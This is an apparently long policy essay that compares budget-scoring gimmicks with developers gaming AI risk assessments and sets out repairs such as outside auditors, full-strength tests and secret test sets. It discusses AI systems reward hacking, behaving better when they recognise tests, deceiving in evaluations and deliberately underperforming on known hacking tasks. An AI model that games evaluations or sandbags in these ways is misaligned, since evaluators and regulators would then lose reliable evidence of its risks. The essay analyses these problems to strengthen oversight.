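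Gaming a test can be much cheaper than redesigning a product. A developer can leave the model unchanged and give it fewer attempts, weaker tools or less time during the test. This saves money, and customers still get the same model, so the developer loses no income. The developer benefits whenever a result showing higher risk would have delayed the release or required expensive safeguards.

Rewriting a checklist costs even less, perhaps only a few hours of a lawyer's time. Often the developer gains little from the change, because the original promise would have been cheap to keep. But keeping a promise to pause development could cost billions, so a developer may have a strong reason to change it before it applies.

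### What the assessor has to accept

CBO has to accept a bill's expiration date even when every sponsor promises to renew the provision. The European Commission has more freedom, because it can designate models below its compute threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Commission also makes the final decision when a developer disputes a classification. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, seek access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Using distillation to stay below the threshold would therefore not guarantee an exemption.

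California has no such power over a model below its threshold, and it doesn't approve safety frameworks in advance for the models it does cover.

Outside evaluators fall somewhere in between. With enough access, they can write their own tests instead of accepting the developer's results. But most depend on the developer for that access, and if they get only a redacted report or two weeks to work, they may have to rely on what the developer tells them.

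Legal power is also of little use without staff to exercise it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and having government bodies verify their claims. They conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Giving an assessor more freedom also has a drawback. CBO can treat identical bills identically because it scores them as written. A regulator that looks beyond the design has to use judgment, so developers will find its decisions harder to predict and easier to call unfair.

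### Who bears the omitted cost

Many of the costs that budget scores omit fall on later taxpayers, when the legislators who approved them may have left office. AI developers are more exposed to the results of their choices. If a model deceives its users, customers may leave within weeks, and that risk gave OpenAI a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Other harms fall partly on people outside the developer. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most. Outsiders also suffer most if a thief copies a model with weak safeguards and gives it to criminals. Tests of dangerous abilities mostly concern harms of this kind, so this premise fits them best. Checklists cover both kinds of harm.

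Whether the premise holds for compute thresholds depends on the model. A developer that trains a harmless model just below the threshold avoids some paperwork without hurting anyone.

### How effort moves toward what people measure

A rule can distort a developer's work even if nobody designs a model around it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity.

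With one measurable task and one that nobody can measure, and a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best reward per unit of measured work comes to:

Best reward = V₁ − V₂ × L

V₁ is the value of each extra unit of measured work, and V₂ is the value of each extra unit of unmeasured work. L is the amount of unmeasured work the employer loses for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose V₁ is 1, V₂ is 3 and L is 0.5. The best reward is then 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so any positive reward would do more harm than good. If the two kinds of work help each other, L is negative. With an L of −0.2, the best reward rises to 1.6, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself.

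The same question arises when a regulator requires tests of hacking ability. If safety staff neglect other risks to prepare for the tests, L is positive. If they discover other problems while building the tests, L may be negative, which would be an extra benefit of the requirement. The effect probably differs between companies, so the model doesn't show that required tests always make things worse.

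Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when a vital task can't be measured, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage. Their result assumes that employees will do some work without a bonus and divide their effort as the employer prefers. AI developers differ because customers and investors reward them for capability and speed whether or not a regulator tests for safety. Removing the tests would not make developers indifferent between safety and other work, so the result is a reason to avoid narrow tests but not to stop testing.

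Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model to an AI system and the people who evaluate it. They assume that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited resources. The system then behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

Measured quality: λ × weight in the evaluation + (1 − λ) × true value

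Unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true value

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the system's behavior follows the evaluation instead of the real goal. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluation measures only one of them, with a weight equal to its true value. The system then gives the unmeasured quality half the weight of the measured one. If each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, a system with 100 units of effort spends 80 on the measured quality and 20 on the other. Total quality is about 5 percent lower than with an even split, which would be best.

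Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, some loss occurs whichever training method the developer uses. Their model doesn't apply if the evaluation covers every quality that matters, or if the system doesn't respond to evaluation. Covering a quality isn't enough by itself, because the evaluation can give it too much or too little weight.

Two tools used by an AI agent may together cause problems that neither causes alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs interact in this way, evaluators' work must grow roughly with the square of the number of tools to keep up. Tests before release will probably cover a smaller share of what matters as developers add tools.

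The analysis so far concerns an AI system under its evaluator, not a company under a law. The analogy is useful but imperfect because Wang and Huang's system has a fixed amount of effort to divide, while a company can hire more people. A developer can add staff for required tests without taking them from other safety work, although it may still take them if skilled people are scarce.

### Objections to the argument

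More capable models earn more money, so developers compete to build the most capable ones. A rule that requires only tests and reports therefore gives them little reason to hold back. Many models have crossed the EU threshold. The European think tank interface estimated that the threshold would cover about 33 models, although the EU code's drafters expected their safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers at a time.

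This is a good objection to the claim that leading developers will stay below compute thresholds. The evidence is incomplete, though, because a count of models above the threshold doesn't show how many developers stopped below it. The objection also has little force against the claim that developers will game safety tests, since a developer can sell the more capable model and still report a reassuring result.

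**The duties are light.** *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a reporting rule that the government proposed under President Biden's 2023 order. Officials expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups said this was far too low, and one technology executive put the annual cost at up to $815,500 per company. Even that is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

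SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. But a company would be very unlikely to redesign a model to avoid sending such a report.

The objection holds for many of today's rules, but it may not hold in the future. European governments were more likely to use accounting tricks when the deficit limit was close to binding. If legislators gave regulators the power to delay a release or stop a training run, developers would have much more to gain from a favorable result. The lack of documented gaming under light rules is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to heavy ones.

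**Companies face lawsuits and can lose their reputations.** The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements under SB 53 may now bring civil liability. That should discourage lying, but a developer can game an assessment without lying, by truthfully reporting the result of an easy test. Yew and colleagues argue that the AI Act's heavy penalties push companies to comply with its letter, while high compliance costs push them to avoid as many of its requirements as they can. Together, these pressures make lawful avoidance more attractive.

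If victims can sue a developer even when its model passed every test, the developer has a reason to care about what the tests omit. Members of Congress have no comparable reason to worry about the tenth year of a tax cut. This liability is probably the best reason to expect less gaming in AI than in budgets. But victims may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model, and a company can't pay more than it has. Damage to a company's reputation also depends on outsiders finding out what happened, which is harder when the developer controls the evidence.

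**Some AI harms can't be undone, whereas budget costs are only money.** Congress can repeal a tax cut or raise another tax, and it repealed the CLASS program before the program had collected any premiums. Nobody can recover every copy of a stolen model or bring back people killed in an attack. The comparison with budgets may therefore make gaming an AI risk assessment seem less serious than it would be.

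This difference affects how much gaming would matter, not how likely it is. It also limits how long regulators can wait for evidence. Auerbach could study more than 20 years of budget laws because Congress survived its mistakes and kept legislating, but an AI regulator might not have that long. But developers would also suffer in a large enough disaster, so those that take the danger seriously have a reason to test honestly.

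*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training a general-purpose AI system hard enough toward an imperfect goal could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that nobody can locate the danger point in advance. The argument assumes that capable systems would tend to protect themselves and resist correction, which some researchers dispute. It is a reason to take the stakes seriously, but it concerns how training affects a model, not how a company responds to a law, so it is not evidence that developers will game their tests.

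### Why AI can be harder to assess than a bill

A member of Congress can choose when a tax cut expires but can't choose how CBO estimates its cost. An AI developer, however, often designs the model, writes and runs the test, and decides which results to publish. This is as if a bill's sponsor also wrote its official score. Even an honest sponsor would be tempted to choose the more favorable of two reasonable methods, and an honest developer faces a similar temptation.

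No body that assesses AI has CBO's standing. CBO couldn't stop the Senate from replacing its baseline in 2025, but it published a current-law estimate, so everyone had an official figure that the majority hadn't chosen.

The nearest US equivalent in AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An assessor that answers informally to the White House would find it harder to publish a finding the president disliked, and critics would have more reason to doubt a favorable one, though the request alone doesn't show that anyone changed a result. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but relies heavily on results that developers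 produce and send to it.

A bill can't change its cost while CBO examines it, but an AI model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for behavior such as deception and detected it at rates from 14 to 73 percent, depending on the model. They suspect that newer models may have done better partly by recognizing the tests.

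## Which budget repairs would work for AI assessment

Six budget repairs have close counterparts in AI. The table lists each one with the closest existing measure from a law, code or developer.

| Budget repair | AI counterpart | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Second, longer estimate | Published forecast of what a model will do with later tools and updates | EU code: a safety margin for later improvements |
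| Test of the final year | Tests at the full strength and scale expected in use | EU code: developers explain how they tried to bring out a model's full abilities |
| Ignoring artificial timing | Adding up compute across related models | EU, California and New York: all of a developer's later training of a model counts |
| Scoring temporary policies as permanent | Assessing a limited release as if it were general | California: reports to the state on risks from internal use |
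| Independent scorekeeper | Outside evaluator with deep access | EU code: outside evaluators, with exceptions; voluntary programs at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Rules that are hard to waive | Thresholds that developers can't revise alone | EU: the compute threshold is in law |

### Forecasts and full-strength tests

CBO's second estimate for Build Back Better showed what the bill would cost if its temporary programs continued. An AI developer could similarly publish, alongside its test results, a forecast of what the model will probably be able to do in a year with better tools and more computation per request. The EU code's safety margin covers some of this improvement, but the developer builds the margin into its own conclusion. Outsiders could check a separate forecast a year later and learn which developers' forecasts to trust.

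The main drawback is error, because abilities can appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring, which hides gradual improvement. But for a cyberattack, whether the model succeeds is often what matters.

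A yes-or-no forecast, like the one the Senate's four-decade rule requires, would be easier to get right than a number. The developer would say only whether it expects the model to cross the next capability threshold within a year. But developers would have a reason to answer "no" if a "yes" brought extra duties, so an outside evaluator should probably make the forecast.

The proposed year-ten test measures a policy once it has reached full size. The AI equivalent would be to test a model with the best tools, the most computation and the most cooperating copies that anyone is likely to use. This would address the weakness Anthropic found in its early tests, some of which lacked basic techniques.

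Such tests can be expensive. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Suppose an ordinary attempt costs one cent and the evaluator has 500 tasks:

Cost at 100,000 times the computation = 500 × $0.01 × 100,000 = $500,000

At a million times, the cost would be $5 million. Evaluators could save money by testing at that level only for harms that would justify an attacker's expense, since a government might pay $10,000 per attempt but a petty criminal won't.

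A developer could also test a model with modest limits on computation and copies, then raise those limits after release, much as a drafter could avoid a year-ten test by moving a cost to year eleven. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a new test before the developer exceeds the tested limits. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can enforce limits on a model that people have downloaded.

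### Related models and limited releases

PAYGO disregards some shifts of money between years, and a compute rule can likewise disregard how a developer divides training among several models. Existing rules count successive rounds of training on one model together, but they leave out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. California's vetoed 2024 bill used another method to cover related models. Its category of "covered model derivative" included exact copies of a covered model, lightly fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software, so a covered model with small changes would have remained subject to the bill.

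Adding up compute across a family of models could subject too many of them to assessment. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and distills 50 small models from it, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each. If the teacher's compute counts toward every small model, each totals 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Yet the teacher is below the threshold, and all 50 small models might be less capable than it is. To avoid 50 full assessments, the regulator could let the developer fully assess only the most capable model and show that the others are no riskier.

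Scoring temporary policies as permanent corresponds to assessing a limited release as if the whole public had access. Without such a rule, a developer can move a model from its own staff to a few customers and then to everyone, and each step may look like a minor extension of the last. As with hurricane relief, the objection is that some limited releases do stay limited. They can also be the cautious choice, for example when a developer lets security teams use a model to fix their software before attackers can use it. A full assessment at the start would delay those fixes.

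Limiting the number of customers makes misuse by them less likely, but a stolen copy is just as dangerous whether the original had 100 users or 100 million. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that thieves could take a company's research methods even if the company had released nothing. A regulator could therefore apply the general-release standard to theft and loss of control from the start, and relax only the rules on misuse until access widens.

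### An outside evaluator in place of a scorekeeper

AI developers still write most of the reports on their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in the company's risk reports (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The most detailed proposal for changing this is the January 2026 paper on auditing by Brundage and colleagues. Auditors would interview staff and examine the inside of a model, its training process and the company's records of how it uses computing power. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would also look at security, internal use and how executives make safety decisions, because a company can be unsafe even if each model passes its tests. Brundage and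 colleagues recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which matches the best current practice, for leading developers in general. Companies closest to the leading edge would aim for the second level, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them.

CBO works for Congress as a whole, but AI companies usually pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and make people wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 goes further on one point by having evaluators rated and assigned to companies to stop "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment would bring evaluators closer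 to CBO's position, since a bill's sponsor can't choose a more lenient scorekeeper.

So far, American developers have given outside assessors access mostly by choice. On September 29 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, as fulfilling that accord. A law could make such access compulsory, but it would need people to carry out the assessments. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the framework for presenting a sequence of steps as a list, without stating the prerequisites on which the audits depend.

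When evaluators who work inside a company share results early, the developer can fix real faults, but it can also keep adjusting the model until it passes. CBO's confidential preliminary scores create a similar problem. Evaluators could reduce this risk by describing the faults they find without revealing the test tasks.

### Thresholds that developers can't revise alone

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, but not developers, amend the EU's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

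*The role of compute thresholds* cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, this is how much compute would match a 10²⁵ FLOP model three years later:

10²⁵ ÷ 2^(36 ÷ 9) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The article concludes that any threshold needs a way to be updated. But the power to amend may go unused, and as of April the Commission had not committed to a change.

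An early draft of California's vetoed bill covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have kept the ability threshold fixed, without amendment, as the compute needed to reach it fell. But benchmarks become less useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did, and a developer might not know before training whether the bill would cover its model. Anthropic's June proposal would require a review of the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

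The capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks are easier to weaken. Even California only requires a developer to publish and justify the change. A stricter rule could let developers tighten a threshold at once but require outside approval to loosen it. A less burdensome rule would apply looser standards only to models whose training starts after the change. Under that rule, Anthropic couldn't have used its narrower security standard for Claude Opus 4. Either rule would make honest mistakes slower to correct, which matters because many early thresholds were guesses.

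The minority party has a reason to enforce the Byrd rule, and AI rules likewise need someone with a reason to object. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should leave states mostly free to go further, and that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Under such a law, state officials and injured people would have their own reasons to challenge a weak standard.

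### Amodei's plan and its critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed legislation that combines several of these repairs. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the main duties. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

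Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI can speed up AI research. After a company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

The wait might not slow progress by much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was limited because research would continue using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly weaker.

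The project's own estimate, from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He calls his assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement generous. Under Amodei's wording, a developer could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones. Suppose "significantly greater" meant 20 percent better on some index. Five improvements of 15 percent would then double the score without triggering a wait:

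1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01

A regulator could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. Anthropic's 2024 framework took a similar approach to retesting.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", by which he meant rules that giant companies can afford and startups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan fails for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small projects. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project and 50 percent to that of a $10 million one.

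How far this counts against the plan depends on whom the law covers. The duties Amodei proposes would apply to frontier companies, so most firms that customize small models would be exempt. But closing the distillation gap with a rule that adds up compute across related models could bring in some of those firms, which would strengthen Sacks's objection. Exempting small models is also risky, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

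Anthropic would gain if the rules kept out competitors. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, and a delay would probably hurt the leading companies most, since rivals could catch up. A commercial motive would be a reason to check the details, especially who pays and who is exempt, but it wouldn't show that outside testing is a bad idea.

Other critics find the plan too weak. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Congress has passed neither version. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

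### Fixed rules, judgment and varied tests

Developers who know a fixed rule in advance can plan how to get around it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power a company uses to make models more capable, with an independent auditor to verify the figures. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year. A company could try to stay under the cap by recording an experiment as customer service or safety research, much as a European government could record a subsidy as a purchase of shares. The auditor would then have to judge what the experiment was for, so even this rule needs some discretion.

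At the other extreme, an assessor could judge the risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the ideal system might be a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors, though it would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run well. Its example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction) per month. Even that limit has something like a budget window, because a company that stayed just within it would run a much larger risk over a year:

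1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

Nobody can yet measure such risks well enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent. Westover makes a similar objection to requiring safety cases before a company can release a model. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Like Sacks, he calls this regulatory capture, but he means that companies would win over the assessors, while Sacks means that companies would shut out competitors.

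Amodei would address this with a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers the government's judgment to the companies'.

Budget history gives reasons to worry about both fixed rules and discretion. Scoring bills as written gave legislators a reason to add sunsets, and in 2025 the Senate Budget chair used his discretion to choose the baseline his party wanted. Discretion prevents gaming only if the person exercising it is secure enough to give an unwelcome answer.

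As a middle course, the regulator could publish which abilities it tests for, where the thresholds are and what happens when a model crosses one, but keep the tasks and dates secret. AI developers need to know the standard, but they don't need to see the tasks in advance. Congress couldn't easily do the same with the budget window, because drafters need to know before a vote whether a bill complies.

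Unannounced checks would be especially useful for safeguards, which can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap in its classifiers. Suppose a gap lets through 10 percent of dangerous requests, and an evaluator secretly sends some requests every month to see whether the classifiers stop them. The chance of missing the gap for eleven months would be:

One request a month: 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31%

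Ten requests a month: 0.9¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.001%

The extra requests would cost very little, although the evaluator would need permanent access and permission to send them.

Results from varied tests are harder to compare, since one developer may get easier tasks than another. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be reproducible where feasible and protected against gaming, but a developer can rehearse for a test that never changes. An evaluator could use a published set of tasks for comparison and a secret set of similar difficulty as a check. If a model did much worse at hacking on the published tasks than on the secret ones, the developer might have trained it to fail the tasks it knew about. This check would fail if the model could recognize both sets as tests and underperformed on both.
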